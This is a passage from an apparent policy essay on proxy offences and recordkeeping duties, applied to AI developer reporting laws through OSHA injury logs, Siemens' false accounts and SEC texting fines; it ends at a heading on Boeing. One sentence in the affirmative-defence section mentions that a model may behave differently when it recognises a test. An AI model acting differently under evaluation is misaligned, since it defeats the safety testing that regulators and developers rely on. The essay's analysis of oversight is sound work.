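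In this invented example, a law requires AI developers to report certain test results before each release. Without the law, each dangerous developer would do 100 units of harm. With it, each attempts 80 units, and inspectors prevent 5 percent of that, which leaves 76. Each safe developer loses 2 units because it delays or abandons useful work to avoid breaking the rule. Each punishment causes a loss of 5 units, and the regulator punishes half of the dangerous developers and a tenth of the safe ones. The table gives the average results per developer across the whole industry.

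| Invented case | Harm avoided | Innocent work lost | Cost of punishment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of developers are dangerous | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 20 percent are dangerous | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | +2.3 |
| 20 percent are dangerous, but they file perfect reports and do the same harm | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −2.0 |

With these numbers, the law does as much good as harm when about 10.4 percent of developers are dangerous. If the true share is close to that, no regulator could estimate it precisely enough to tell whether the law is worth having.

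In the bottom row, dangerous developers stop breaking the reporting rule but release the same models as before (H(s) = 100, p = 0 and c = 0), so the regulator punishes only safe developers that make mistakes. Bystranowski and Mungan recognise that heavy penalties can cause this distortion. A small fine may leave some offenders willing to break the proxy rule, but a very large one may persuade them to obey it and find another way to do the harm. Raising the penalty further deters no more harm but may still frighten innocent people. In the example, the law does more harm than good once slightly more than half of the dangerous developers obey the reporting rule but still release the same models.

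A regulator can make this response harder by choosing its questions carefully. If it asks for the full results of tests it selected, a developer with a dangerous model may have to choose between lying and revealing the problem. If it asks only whether the developer has a safety policy, the developer can truthfully answer yes and release the model anyway.

Even a token penalty can be worthwhile if the harm that inspectors prevent by acting early is worth more than the fixed cost of catching both guilty and innocent people. Formally, pH(0) must exceed k[c(0) + b(0)(1−γ)/γ], where c(0) and b(0) are the shares punished when the penalty is close to zero. (The published version leaves out H(0), which amounts to setting it at 1.) This result supports small fines for missing reports if each missing report also triggers an inspection of the model.

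Bystranowski and Mungan use the same reasoning to explain why some proxy offences are easier to defend than others. Police often find burglary tools during searches they were making anyway, so k is small. Border officers already screen luggage, and an honest traveller with a lot of cash only has to fill in a form, so both k and B are small. Bystranowski and Mungan don't estimate these quantities from data, and they describe the formula as a guide to which questions a legislature should ask.

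The formula is least reliable when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose that only 1 percent of developers are dangerous, but that each would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 100. If the reporting law still reduced that harm in the same proportions, its net benefit would be 21.5 units per developer, which would justify almost any amount of paperwork. But that result assumes that a reporting rule deters a fifth of a catastrophic harm, and there is no evidence that it does. The formula also leaves out any loss of legitimacy and the direct value of a report that helps other companies fix the same fault.

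### Objections from desert

The formula allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the harm of punishing an innocent person, and many philosophers of punishment reject that. Moore objects to proxy offences partly because they evade the standard of proof covertly. He thinks a legislature that wants to convict on weaker evidence should change the rules of procedure openly. Teichman (2017), in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, points out that Moore has accepted that even a preponderance standard could be defensible in criminal cases, because letting guilty people escape is also an injustice.

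Moore also objects to the preventive use of proxy offences. He writes that punishing a harmless act because it is a convenient moment to intervene "gives liberty a strong kick in the teeth right at the start". This objection is strong against imprisoning someone for owning a crowbar, but weaker against an inspection or a short delay to a product, because neither involves declaring that anyone has done wrong.

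Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?*, conclude that there is not. They would replace most of the criminal code with a single crime, roughly that of knowingly taking unjustified risks with other people's interests. An obvious reply is that such a crime is too vague and that people need precise rules, such as speed limits, which Alexander and Ferzan also count as proxies. They answer that there are other cures for vagueness and that proxy crimes create problems of their own:

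- People can break a proxy rule without knowing that it exists. A small AI company might never have heard of a filing duty, but it would know if it was gambling with other people's safety.
- The punishment may not match the blame. Two companies that miss the same deadline may pay the same fine, although one was hiding a failed test and the other had lost a member of staff.
- Obeying the rule can be dangerous. If a developer may not change a model without a full round of new tests, for example, it may have to delay an urgent repair.
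- A single act can lead to several punishments. One careless release might break separate rules on testing, reporting and keeping records.

They also deny that proxy crimes are merely preventive measures, like walls and speed bumps. A conviction condemns a particular person, whereas a speed bump slows every driver, including those who have done nothing wrong. An AI law that made every developer wait 30 days before a release would be more like a speed bump.

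Lee (2022), in *Proxy Crimes and Overcriminalization*, replies that Alexander and Ferzan's rejection is incomplete without a theory of the state, because whether someone deserves punishment for breaking a harmless rule depends partly on whether the state was entitled to demand obedience. In *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality* (Lee, 2021), he discusses offences that are wrong only because the law forbids them, such as giving honest investment advice without registering, and suggests that people can deserve some blame for disobedience even when the act itself was harmless. On this view, a developer that knowingly ignores a fair reporting rule has done something wrong even if its model is safe. But that blame doesn't depend on what the regulator suspects about the model, so it justifies only an ordinary penalty for ignoring the rule.

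The dispute also concerns what the presumption of innocence means. On a narrow reading, it applies only at trial. If a prosecutor proves beyond reasonable doubt that a traveller failed to declare cash, the traveller is guilty of that offence and nobody has punished an innocent person. On a broader reading, a legislature should not make something a crime unless it is confident that people who do it deserve punishment. Bystranowski thinks the broader reading fits retributivism better, and it rules out most proxy offences.

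He also gives two reasons why a strict standard may fail to protect the innocent. First, proxy rules can be clearer than the alternatives. Suppose courts may infer drug dealing from possession of a "large quantity" of cocaine. A user who doesn't deal cannot tell how much is too much, but can easily stay below a fixed limit of 28 grams. Second, the economist Louis Kaplow argues that if courts demand stronger proof, innocent people worry less about looking suspicious, so more of them do things that lead to charges. Courts would convict a smaller share of the innocent people charged, but the total number of wrongful convictions could still rise. This is only a theoretical possibility, and it depends on how many people change their behaviour.

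An AI developer can plan around a duty to report every training run above a stated size more easily than a duty to report any run that "may be dangerous". The clearer rule will cover some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones, but honest companies will know when they are complying.

### Lighter penalties for weaker evidence

Teichman defends proxy offences as a way to match the penalty to the evidence. At trial, guilt is all or nothing, so an official goes free if the proof of bribery falls just short. A gratuities offence allows a lighter sentence for someone who has probably taken a bribe. Teichman thinks much of criminal law already works this way, though judges do not describe it in those terms.

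The legal economist Henrik Lando argued that sentences should rise with the strength of the evidence, because punishment deters more when it falls on people who are more likely to be guilty. Teichman points out that this reasoning instead supports the ordinary rule of punishing only when the proof is strongest. In his example, ten years of prison are divided between two equally common groups of defendants, one 95 percent likely to be guilty and the other 90 percent. An equal division gives an expected sanction on the guilty of 4.625 years, and a 7:3 division in favour of the stronger cases raises it to 4.675. Giving all ten years to the stronger cases raises it further, to 4.75.

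Talia Fisher makes another argument that applies only to prison. The first year of a sentence usually hurts more than the last because prisoners adapt, so frequent short sentences may deter more than rare long ones. Fines tend to have the opposite effect, because each additional dollar a person loses hurts more than the one before. A rare but ruinous fine could therefore deter more than frequent small ones. This matters for AI because regulators would mostly be fining companies.

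Teichman relies on three more general arguments. Lighter penalties frighten fewer innocent people, which partly makes up for convicting on weaker evidence. Repeat offenders learn from experience and tend to ignore a punishment they have rarely or never seen. The third argument, the most relevant to AI, concerns offenders who know in advance that nobody will be able to prove the case. A sophisticated banker can arrange a deal so that it always looks like aggressive but legal business. If the banker believes the chance of conviction is zero, even a very long sentence does not deter them, whereas a modest penalty for something provable does. A developer might reason the same way if it expects experts to disagree about its model indefinitely.

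Punishing a proxy becomes risky when its penalty approaches the one for the core harm. Lee notes that failing to report cash at the border can lead to five years in prison. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), officers found more than $350,000 in undeclared cash in a traveller's false-bottomed suitcase. He said he was carrying it to repay a legitimate loan, and the government did not prove that it came from crime. Customs tried to keep the entire sum, but the Supreme Court held that this was "grossly disproportional" to a mere reporting offence. Bystranowski observes that the majority never asked how often honest travellers fail to declare such sums. If almost everyone who hides cash in a false-bottomed suitcase is a money launderer, Teichman's approach would support a much heavier penalty than the Court allowed.

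An AI agency would face the same choice when it set a fine. Suppose the penalty for releasing a dangerous model is $100 million, and the agency thinks that 30 percent of developers that fail to file a report have released one. It could fine each of these developers 30 percent of the full penalty, or $30 million, or it could fine them only for the missing report, which might be $50,000. The larger fine would deter more, but 70 percent of the companies that paid it would have released a safe model, and the 30 percent figure would be a guess. Until someone has measured how often missing reports accompany dangerous models, the smaller fine is easier to defend, perhaps with increases for repeated or deliberate breaches.

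### What people think they are punishing

The public is also supposed to learn from a criminal conviction what the offender did wrong. Proxy offences make this less clear, a problem related to the poor signals that pretextual charges send. If a court convicts a suspected dealer of possessing 30 grams of cocaine, lawyers may understand that the real target is dealing, while the public thinks the wrong is possession. *Uncertainty and Condemnation* (Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki, 2024) tested experimentally whether the two groups think differently.

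The researchers recruited 426 Polish-speaking volunteers, mainly through social media. Of these, 208 were law students or had a law degree. Each volunteer read two invented cases. In one, a mayor accepted hunting weapons worth about 160,000 zlotys from a businessman and left them off his declaration of assets. In the other, a man quarrelling with his brother over an inheritance carried a pistol without a permit.

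Each case had three versions, which the researchers assigned at random. In two of them, the evidence suggested a serious crime. It suggested bribery in the mayor's case, where a subordinate had made a planning decision that helped a company linked to the businessman. It suggested attempted murder in the gun case, where the man had apparently threatened his brother and gone to his brother's building with the gun. The prosecutor worried about proving the serious crime, but charged it anyway in one version and charged only the missing declaration or the illegal gun in the other. In the third version, there was no sign of the serious crime, and the prosecutor brought the lesser charge. The prosecutor asked for the same sentence in every version, three years for the mayor and five for the man with the gun.

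| Charge and evidence | Estimated conviction rate | Average sentence from those who convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crime, suspicious evidence | 27 percent | 36.6 months |
| Lesser offence, same suspicious evidence | 90 percent | 28.7 months |
| Lesser offence, no sign of the serious crime | 85 percent | 17.4 months |

The lesser charge more than tripled the conviction rate on identical evidence, so a proxy does give the prosecutor the advantage its defenders expect. Suspicion of the uncharged crime made little difference to whether volunteers convicted on the lesser charge, and the five-point gap could be due to chance. But the suspicion added about 11 months to the sentence, so the volunteers were in effect punishing a crime that the prosecutor had not charged.

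Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that laypeople tend to take a proxy charge at face value, while lawyers see it as a means of reaching the serious crime, but the evidence for this contrast is thin. Suspicion of the serious crime raised the lawyers' conviction rate for the lesser offence by about nine percentage points, which was barely statistically significant, and had little effect on the laypeople's. A direct comparison found no reliable difference between the groups in the effect of suspicion, though it did find that lawyers were more sensitive to a switch from the lesser charge to the serious one. In sentencing, suspicion added about 12 months among lawyers and 11 among laypeople, so laypeople were not taking the charge at face value there. Their sentences were also about seven and a half months longer overall.

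The sample was not representative, and Polish lawyers have a reputation for applying rules strictly. Polish prosecutors also tend to bring both of the lesser charges even when they suspect nothing worse, and many people would consider carrying an illegal gun wrong in itself. The volunteers were sentencing individuals to prison and might have treated a company facing a fine differently.

Even so, the extra 11 months are a warning for an AI regulator. Officials who have heard that a model may be dangerous will probably impose a larger fine for its missing paperwork, perhaps without realizing it. An agency could guard against this by publishing a fixed scale of fines or having someone unaware of the suspicion set the amount.

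Proxy offences may also weaken the stigma of a conviction. Mungan made this argument formally in *Stigma Dilution and Over-Criminalization* (2016), which he and Bystranowski cite in their joint article. Part of the penalty for a crime comes from other people, such as employers who will not hire someone with a criminal record. If the state convicts many people of trivial offences, a record becomes weaker evidence of bad character and employers care less about it. Serious offenders then lose less when they are caught, so a law meant to deter serious crime may instead weaken deterrence.

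Suppose a public register lists ten AI companies with safety violations, and eight of them released dangerous models. A hospital choosing a supplier would sensibly avoid all ten. If the regulator then adds 90 companies that filed reports late but had safe models, only 8 percent of those listed are dangerous, and the hospital may stop checking the register. The effect is smaller if the register clearly shows what each company did and customers read the details. It also depends on how much AI developers fear damage to their reputation compared with the fine.

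### Letting the accused prove that there was no harm

Bystranowski and Mungan propose an affirmative defence, meaning facts that excuse the accused if the accused can prove them. An official charged with accepting an illegal gift could avoid conviction by proving that there was no bargain. The law would keep much of its deterrent effect because the prosecutor would still not have to prove a bargain, but an official who had received an innocent birthday present could be acquitted.

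The legislature can adjust the defence by choosing how strong the proof must be. If the accused must prove innocence beyond reasonable doubt, few people will succeed, whether guilty or innocent. If the accused only has to show that innocence is more likely than not, more of both will go free. Bystranowski and Mungan argue that some version of the defence is nearly always better than none. Even a very demanding version helps the few innocent people who have excellent evidence, and it barely helps the guilty.

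The defence also encourages people to produce evidence. If the prosecutor must prove a bargain, the official goes free when neither side has evidence, but an official who must raise the defence will be convicted if he stays silent. This makes sense if the official can find the relevant letters and witnesses more easily than the prosecutor. American courts limit shifting the burden in criminal cases, but in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the Supreme Court allowed a state to do so when it had written the issue as a defence and not as part of the crime. Even Alexander and Ferzan would let people accused of breaking some precise rules show that their conduct was harmless, if they had also taken seriously the chance that they were wrong and the value of following rules.

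If a defence in the invented reporting example halves both the useful work that safe developers give up and the share of them that the regulator punishes, the net benefit rises from −0.1 to about +1.0 when 10 percent of developers are dangerous. Some dangerous developers may also use the defence successfully. If the regulator then punishes 40 percent of dangerous developers instead of 50 percent, and each attempts 85 units of harm instead of 80, the net benefit is still +0.6. A defence that was much easier to abuse could erase the gain.

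Bystranowski and Mungan acknowledge that the argument for the defence fails when innocent people are unlikely to have evidence of their innocence. An AI developer would be in that position if it had to prove that its model was safe. The developer has better access to the model than the regulator does, but its test results also vary from run to run, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Even a careful developer would fail to meet a high standard of proof, and a careless one could meet a low standard by choosing flattering tests.

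A narrower defence would work better. A developer that missed a filing deadline could be allowed to show, on the balance of probabilities, that it ran the required tests on time, that the results contained nothing it should have acted on, and that it sent them to the regulator as soon as it discovered the mistake. It could prove all this with dated logs and messages, and the regulator would get the information it originally wanted. Because a late report can itself do harm, the defence might reduce the fine to a small fixed sum instead of cancelling it. Every developer would have a reason to keep logs, because without them it could not prove the defence.

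## Recordkeeping penalties: workplace injury logs and company accounts

A developer can defend itself with dated logs only if the regulator has reason to trust them. American regulators have relied on companies' own records for decades. In the 1980s, workplace safety inspectors used factories' injury logs to decide which ones to inspect, and many of the logs were wrong. Federal prosecutors and the securities regulator have punished companies for false accounts, often because the accounts concealed bribes.

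### An injury log that could send the inspector away

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires American employers to record every work-related illness, and every injury that needs more than first aid. Each log entry gives the worker's name, the date, a short description and the number of days the worker was absent or on restricted duty. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, needed a way to choose which sites to inspect. In fiscal year 1987 it was responsible for about 78,000 high-hazard manufacturing sites and made 7,500 targeted safety inspections in manufacturing.

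GAO's *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988) describes a shortcut that OSHA adopted in 1981. On arriving at a factory, the inspector used its injury log to calculate the rate of lost-workday injuries, meaning those that led to days off or restricted work, per 100 full-time workers. If the rate was below the national average for manufacturing, the inspector left without seeing the factory floor. About half of OSHA's targeted safety inspections ended this way in fiscal year 1984.

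Suppose a factory had 200 full-time workers and the national average was 4.2 lost-workday injuries per 100 workers. Nine such injuries would give the factory a rate of 4.5 and trigger a full inspection. If the manager left one out of the log, the rate would fall to 4.0 and the factory would avoid the full inspection. The manager would have little to fear, because in 1984 and 1985 OSHA cited only eight employers for significant recordkeeping violations and fined them $17,000 in total.

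GAO surveyed 22 state and territorial safety programmes and found that 13 had declined to adopt the shortcut. Officials from five of the 13 called it an inefficient use of resources, and officials from four said it encouraged employers to under-report injuries.

### How much employers left out

*The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (Ruser and Smith, 1988) estimates the size of the distortion. OSHA did not use records checks in every state or industry, so Ruser and Smith could compare plants that might face one with plants that would not. Their sample was 3,059 plants that had not been inspected. They compared changes in reported injury rates after 1981 at high-hazard plants subject to the checks with changes at similar plants in states that had not adopted them, and at low-hazard plants, which were exempt. Using four statistical models, they estimated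 that the prospect of a records check lowered reported rates by 5 to 14 percent. GAO, summarising the same research, put the resulting under-reporting at up to 7 percent.

The researchers acknowledged that some of the fall could have been real, because a manager who knows that an inspector will check the injury rate may also try to prevent injuries. Their later paper, *Reestimating OSHA's Effects* (Ruser and Smith, 1991), makes this less likely. It found no evidence that OSHA's inspections, or the threat of them, reduced injuries. If full inspections had no measurable effect on safety, checking only the log probably had little effect.

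In a 1987 audit, OSHA officers visited about 200 randomly chosen factories in Massachusetts and Missouri and reconstructed each injury log from medical records, compensation claims and interviews with workers. The original logs had left out about 25 percent of lost-workday injuries. The logged total for all injuries was only about 10 percent too low, and two factories accounted for most of that gap, according to Conway and Svenson (1998), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Rates*. The sample was too small to give a national figure.

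The audit's 25 percent is well above Ruser and Smith's estimates, which suggests that avoiding inspection was only one reason for the omissions. Many employers misunderstood the rules, which ran to 83 pages. Of 70 employers that omitted injuries they should have recorded, 31 also listed injuries they did not need to. Others gave recordkeeping to untrained staff, wanted to contest compensation claims or hoped to win a safety contest. But at 9 percent of the factories, the officers judged that the omissions were wilful, substantially lowered the injury rate, or brought it below the average that triggered a full inspection.

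Ordinary inspections missed most of this. The officers cited 75 percent of the audited factories for some recordkeeping violation, whereas OSHA found such violations in only 8 percent of all its inspections in fiscal year 1987. In a sample of those ordinary cases, most of the violations were for having no log. An inspector can see at once that a log is missing but has to check a log against other evidence to find that it is false, so OSHA was catching careless employers more often than dishonest ones.

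A low injury rate was also weak evidence of a safe factory. From January 1986, OSHA fully inspected every tenth site on its list regardless of the log. GAO reviewed 148 of these inspections and found that 50 were at factories with below-average injury rates, which would have avoided a full inspection under the old procedure. Inspectors found at least one serious violation at 60 percent of these 50 factories, compared with 76 percent of factories at or above the average. Factories with higher rates averaged 3.5 serious violations and those with lower rates 2.1, so the logs were useful for deciding where to inspect first, but a low rate was a poor reason to skip a factory.

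### Larger fines and rising injury counts

In 1986 OSHA began to fine employers up to $10,000 for each instance of an "egregious" violation. Previously, $10,000 was the limit for each rule broken, however many times the employer broke it. OSHA decided what was egregious based on factors such as past citations, bad faith and intent to mislead. In the 21 months to September 1987, it proposed more than $10 million in fines against 65 employers for significant recordkeeping violations. Nine of these employers had earlier avoided a full inspection because their logs showed few injuries. One of the nine, a meatpacker that OSHA fined $690,000, had avoided it twice.

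If the fines made injury logs more accurate, recorded injuries should have gone up, and they did. Conway and Svenson give a national rate of 7.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 1986, 8.3 in 1987 and 8.6 in 1988. But they also point out that injuries tend to rise when the economy is growing, and OSHA was cutting back the shortcut at the same time. By March 1988 its inspectors had to walk through the hazardous areas of every factory they visited, so employers could no longer keep them out with a false log. We can't separate the effect of the fines from that of removing the reward for lying in these figures.

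Later counts were no easier to interpret. The recorded rate fell from 8.9 in 1992 to 7.4 in 1996, which Conway and Svenson attribute mainly to reforms of workers' compensation and to company safety programmes. FMLink's *Study says drop in workplace injuries may be due to reporting changes* (2007) describes another study, which attributed 83 percent of a longer decline to changes OSHA made to the recording rules in 1995 and 2001. A regulator counting AI incidents would have the same trouble if it changed its definition of an incident every few years.

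Deaths are much harder to leave out of a log than injuries. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, told Congress that the rate of deaths at work fell from 18 per 100,000 workers in 1970 to 3.6 in 2016, so American workplaces probably did become safer. He also put serious injuries at more than three million a year, but called that figure "likely a significant undercount".

### False accounts and foreign bribes

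The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids companies to pay foreign officials to win or keep business. Its accounting provisions require companies with shares on American markets to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls, meaning procedures that ensure managers have properly authorised each payment. The Department of Justice enforces the Act through criminal cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil cases against listed companies.

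Suppose a company pays a consultant $100,000 and records it as the fee for a market study. To prove bribery, a prosecutor has to trace the money through the consultant to an official and show that the company meant to buy a favour. The witnesses and bank records may all be abroad, and the consultant and the official have reason to keep quiet. To prove a false entry, the prosecutor only has to show that there was no study and, in a criminal case, that someone at the company knew this. Most of that evidence is in the company's own files.

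False accounts can themselves harm investors, who rely on them, so the accounting provisions are only partly a proxy for bribery. A company also breaks these provisions by hiding an innocent but embarrassing payment.

The largest early test was the case of Siemens, a German engineering company that came under the accounting provisions in March 2001, when it listed its shares in New York. Over the next six years, according to the Department of Justice's *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty* (2008), Siemens paid out about $1.36 billion through channels such as slush funds and cash desks. It intended $805.5 million of this at least partly as bribes. Investigators could not establish the purpose of the other $554.5 million.

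The Department's *Sentencing Memorandum* lists the methods of concealment. Managers backdated sham consulting contracts and paid against false invoices. Company rules required two managers to approve each payment, but some payments went through with one signature. Some managers signed on removable sticky notes, so that nobody could later tell who had approved the payments.

| Case | Charges | Amount |
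|---|---|---|
| Siemens AG, criminal | Internal controls; books and records | $448.5 million |
| Siemens Argentina, criminal | Conspiracy to falsify books and records | $0.5 million |
| Siemens Bangladesh and Siemens Venezuela, criminal | Conspiracy to bribe and to falsify books and records | $0.5 million each |
| Siemens AG, SEC civil case | Bribery; internal controls; books and records | $350 million |
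| Siemens AG, two Munich cases, 2007 and 2008 | Corrupt payments; failure to supervise staff | About $856 million |

Siemens's parent company did not admit to a criminal charge of bribery in the United States, as Foley & Lardner pointed out in *Siemens Settles Largest Ever FCPA Enforcement Action* (2008). The Argentine subsidiary was not charged with bribery either, although it had made about $31 million in corrupt payments and recorded them as consulting or legal fees. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, which keeps a database of these cases, the Justice Department had never before brought criminal charges against a company under the accounting provisions.

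Prosecutors seem to have chosen the accounting charges for reasons other than a lack of proof. Lawyers and accountants hired by Siemens had carried out more than 1,750 interviews in 34 countries and given the Department their findings. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Siemens to pay fines in criminal probe*, when reporters asked Matthew Friedrich, the official in charge, why there was no bribery charge, he cited the company's cooperation, reforms and acceptance of an outside monitor. According to the memorandum, prosecutors also considered the risk that governments would bar Siemens from public contracts, which would have hurt innocent employees and shareholders. The accounting charges let both sides settle without that risk.

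The settlement also avoided the poor signal that Richman and Stuntz criticise in pretextual cases, because the public could see that the company's real offence was bribery rather than bad bookkeeping. Friedrich said publicly that bribery had been "standard operating procedure" at Siemens, and the court papers described the payments country by country.

The fine also depended on the bribes. Federal sentencing guidelines start from the loss or gain from an offence, but the Department considered this impractical to calculate for thousands of contracts. It instead used the $805.5 million in corrupt payments and added $38 million in profits from contracts that Siemens subsidiaries had won by paying kickbacks to the Iraqi government. Multipliers for the seriousness of the offence produced a range of $1.35 billion to $2.70 billion. The actual fine was about a third of the minimum, because of the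 company's cooperation and the other penalties it was paying. Basing a penalty for false records on the size of the core harm is easier to defend here than in a case of mere suspicion, because Siemens had agreed not to contest the facts.

### Did the accounting cases reduce bribery?

The accounting provisions did not stop Siemens from falsifying its books throughout its first six years on the New York exchange, or expose the falsification. The investigation began in November 2006, when Munich prosecutors raided the company's offices, and Siemens reported itself to the American authorities only afterwards. But the threat of criminal charges for false books may have seemed remote, because no company had yet faced any.

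After the raids, Siemens replaced nearly all its senior leaders, expanded its compliance staff to more than 500, and temporarily stopped hiring or paying business consultants. It then kept far fewer of them. The cut in consultants is the most encouraging change, because most of the bribes had passed through them. But none of these changes measures bribery, and a change at one company after a $1.6 billion settlement is weak evidence about companies that expect never to be caught.

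Yockey (2012), in *Choosing Governance*, doubts that enforcement has encouraged the right precautions. He argues that it rewards companies for static compliance programmes, which cannot keep up as the risk of corruption changes. He does not want weaker enforcement. He thinks complaints of excessive enforcement are often exaggerated and that the Act may be under-enforced. He bases his case on companies' incentives rather than a count of bribes. Bribes are hard to count because a successful one leaves no victim who knows to complain, and a rise in prosecutions could mean either more bribery or better detection.

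### Cosmetic compliance

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec uses the term "cosmetic compliance" for programmes that make a company look law-abiding without changing what it does. American law often reduces a company's liability if it had an "effective" compliance programme, such as a code of conduct with staff training. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argues that companies can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and that courts struggle to tell afterwards whether it worked. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, a company's failure to prevent a crime did not by itself show that its programme was ineffective.

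Krawiec objects that the law gives companies credit for compliance programmes with little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct. She expects two harms to follow. A company that profits from breaking the law can buy a programme, reduce its penalty and carry on. Honest companies must buy the same programme, because without one they would face harsh penalties if an employee broke the law. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations and that some programmes may help them.

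Siemens had many of the outward signs of effective internal controls. It had compliance, legal and internal audit departments, but the Justice Department's investigation found that all of them had played a significant part in the violations. Its two-approval rule also looked like a safeguard to anyone who read the company's procedures.

Krawiec's criticism applies less to a duty to record particular events. A prosecutor can check a ledger against the facts because it gives a date, amount, recipient and reason for each payment, whereas a code of conduct contains nothing to check. A false document created to support an entry can later help prove what the company was hiding. At Siemens, the invented consulting contracts were evidence that managers knew the payments were improper. The Department wrote that it could trace the money only because Siemens began preserving its documents immediately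 after the raids.

The strongest general reason for recordkeeping duties is that without records, a regulator that suspects a core harm years later may have nothing to examine, even if it can legally demand everything. Records can also be useful outside enforcement. Employers and workers use injury logs to find dangerous machines, and a developer's engineers could use incident logs to find faults in a model. But a record is useful as evidence only if someone eventually compares it with the facts, and at Siemens nobody did so for years.

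### Fines for missing text messages

The SEC relied on a similar argument when it began fining financial firms over employees' text messages. Its rules, which date from long before mobile phones, require brokers and investment advisers to keep their business communications. Many employees were discussing business on WhatsApp or by personal text, and their firms kept no copies. In December 2021, the SEC and the commodities regulator fined JPMorgan Chase $200 million. The SEC later counted 95 such actions from fiscal year 2022 onwards, with $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million each. The final batch was against 12 firms in January 2025, and GRIP, a compliance news service, reported it in the last days of Gary Gensler's time as chair.

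Critics objected that the fines were unrelated to any harm. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* called them inconsistent and surprisingly high, given that the SEC had not alleged fraud, harm to customers or improper profits. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called them "astonishing" for much the same reason, according to Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines*.

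Gensler argued in defence that books and records "are really important to control the risk in your firms" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must Know Tips for Compliant Texting*, 2025). Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025) concedes that many unapproved messages harm no investor, but argues that the rule exists to keep people accountable. If traders arrange a fraud by text and the messages disappear, an investigator may never find out.

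That argument supports having the rule, but it does not show how large the fines should be. We would expect to see no proven fraud whether the missing messages had hidden it or were harmless. Unlike Capone's prosecutors, the SEC was enforcing a preventive rule across an industry rather than pursuing a particular bank it believed guilty of something worse. The size of the fines should therefore have depended on how much evidence is usually lost when messages are not kept, and nobody had measured that.

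Paul Atkins changed the SEC's priorities after becoming chair in 2025. In its enforcement results for fiscal year 2025, the SEC (2026) grouped the 95 actions with some cryptocurrency and dealer registration cases, and wrote that they had "identified no direct investor harm" and produced no benefit for investors. It called them a misallocation of resources and a sign of bias towards the number of cases. The claim of no benefit goes too far. *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) reported that experts thought the campaign had improved firms' recordkeeping. It is still unknown whether better recordkeeping has prevented or exposed any fraud.

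The SEC did not return the money. Holland & Knight (2025) reports that it refused several firms' requests to revise their settlements to match the better terms that later firms had obtained. The rules also remained in force. Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025) discusses a case in which a court allowed a contested charge to proceed because "the rules say what they say". A firm could reasonably conclude that its penalty had depended on when it settled and who led the SEC. This loss of legitimacy differs from the one in pretextual cases because the SEC had stated its reasons openly and later rejected them.

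### Who writes the record, and what happens to bad news

People who write a record that may be used against them have a reason to leave things out. The injury log depended on managers whose bonuses sometimes fell when injuries rose. Conway and Svenson also describe employers that denied overtime or promotion to workers who reported an injury, and group prizes that everyone lost if one person reported an injury. The pressure could extend to doctors and nurses. According to *Pressure on occ health to underreport*, 44 percent of occupational health practitioners in a later GAO survey said pressure had at least a minor effect on whether employers recorded injuries accurately, and 15 percent said it had a major effect.

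Computer logs remove some of this discretion. A server can record when a test started and what it returned without anyone choosing whether to record an embarrassing result. The developer still decides which tests to run and how long to keep the logs, and an employee still has to judge whether a strange result counts as an incident. So a regulator should ask for automatic records where they exist, and use written summaries as a guide to them.

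Auditors also need evidence other than the records a company prepares for them. The officers who reconstructed injury logs in 1987 used medical files and talked to workers, which took about 40 hours at each factory, compared with 10 for an ordinary inspection. OSHA decided that it did not have the resources to do this routinely. Getting information from workers' complaints took less effort. In six of 14 inspections with significant recordkeeping fines that GAO examined, OSHA had uncovered the violations through complaints from employees or unions. The trade publication Reliable Plant reported that GAO later recommended that OSHA require its auditors to interview workers and check records sooner after an injury.

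Better audits allow smaller fines. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer saves $1 million by hiding an incident. If audits uncover one hidden incident in ten, the fine must exceed $10 million to make hiding unprofitable on average. If audits uncover half of them, a fine of just over $2 million is enough. A smaller fine also does less damage when an auditor mistakes an honest error for a lie. This is a real risk, since many of the factories that left out some injuries also recorded others they shouldn't have.

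The most important factor is whether telling the truth makes things worse for the person who tells it. Siemens learned far more about its own bribery after October 2007, when it promised all but its most senior employees that it would not dismiss them or sue them for damages if they disclosed what they knew. More than 100 people gave information under this amnesty and a later leniency programme, including many who had previously given incomplete or untruthful accounts. The amnesty worked even though it did not bind prosecutors.

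A regulator cannot promise to ignore reports of dangerous faults, because they are good reasons to inspect, but it can avoid making silence safer than reporting. If it inspected only the AI developers that reported many incidents, it would repeat OSHA's mistake of 1981. It could instead inspect some developers at random, regardless of what they had reported, and fine them for concealing an incident but not for the number they disclose. Developers that reported many incidents might still face more questions, but reporting few would not guarantee that a developer avoided inspection.

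## False reports to safety regulators: Boeing's flight software and Cruise's robotaxi

A false statement to a safety regulator can do more damage than a false injury log, because the log describes past accidents, while the regulator may rely on the statement to decide how people can use a machine. Boeing misled the American aviation regulator about its flight software before two of its airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete account after one of its driverless cars injured a pedestrian. In both cases, prosecutors charged the company with the deception, not with causing the deaths or injuries.

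### What Boeing's software did

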